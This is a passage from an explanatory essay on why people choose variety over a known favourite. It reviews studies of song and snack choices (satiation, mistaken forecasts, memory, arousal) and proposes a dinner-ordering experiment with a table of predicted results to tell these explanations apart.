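Some people may want variety even though they know they would enjoy repetition more. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) found in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* that people switched to options they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. *How Variety Alters Experience* (Brown and Feinberg, 2004) quotes their report that listeners "did not become satiated with top-ranked songs". Listeners also did not enjoy a favourite more after hearing a song they liked less.

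Listeners can tire of a song if they hear it often enough. *Is Variety the Spice of Life* describes another of the 1999 experiments, in which people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession and enjoyed it much less after the sixth time. But this satiation didn't explain why people switched away from their favourites when songs played at an ordinary pace.

Ratner and colleagues found a possible reason in three of their studies. Looking back, people rated a varied sequence more highly than one made up only of favourites, although they had enjoyed it less at the time. Someone who cares about their memories could reasonably give up some enjoyment now for a better memory later. To represent that preference, we would only have to include the memory in the history. But if people choose variety because they misremember how much they enjoyed it, they are making a mistake,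 similar to the one Kahneman and Snell's yogurt eaters made about their future enjoyment.

Another listening study suggests that people choose more variety than they enjoy. In *Which Is Better* (2001), Read, Antonides and colleagues asked people to choose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. People who chose both at once were more likely to pick a varied set, but people liked the sets with little variety most.

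A wish for stimulation may also play a part. Gullo (2019) reports that people's taste for variety changes during the day along with their body temperature, a measure of physiological arousal, and that sunlight affects the pattern. A false belief about next week's yogurt wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. Puig's equations fit both a wish for stimulation and satiation, so we would need to measure something besides choices to tell them apart.

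### Data that would separate the explanations

To find out why a particular diner orders variety, we could have her choose a month of dinners in advance and predict how much she will enjoy each one. We would then serve her favourite repeatedly, ask her to rate it each time, show her the ratings, and let her choose another month of dinners. The results would differ depending on which of the three main explanations is correct.

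| Explanation | Enjoyment of the repeated favourite | Her forecast | Her next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real satiation | Falls | Accurate | Still varied |
| Mistaken forecast | Hardly falls | Too low | Less varied |
| Wish for variety itself | Hardly falls | Accurate | Still varied |

We would also have to vary the gap between dinners, because someone who tires of nightly curry may be happy to have it every Friday. To check for bracketing, we could ask her to choose the same month's dinners twice on the same day, once as a single menu and once as thirty separate choices. Someone who wants variety for its own sake should order much the same dinners both times.

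If she still changed her orders during the month, we could ask how much of a payment due a year later she would give up for each change. Suppose that, when asked in advance, she would give up $3 to have pasta instead of a second curry. If she would also give up an average of $3 when asked on the night, over many such evenings, her change of order on any one evening is no evidence of inconsistency. If the average on the night is only 50 cents, either she misjudged how bored she would be or curry is harder to resist when it is close, and her ratings would help us decide which.
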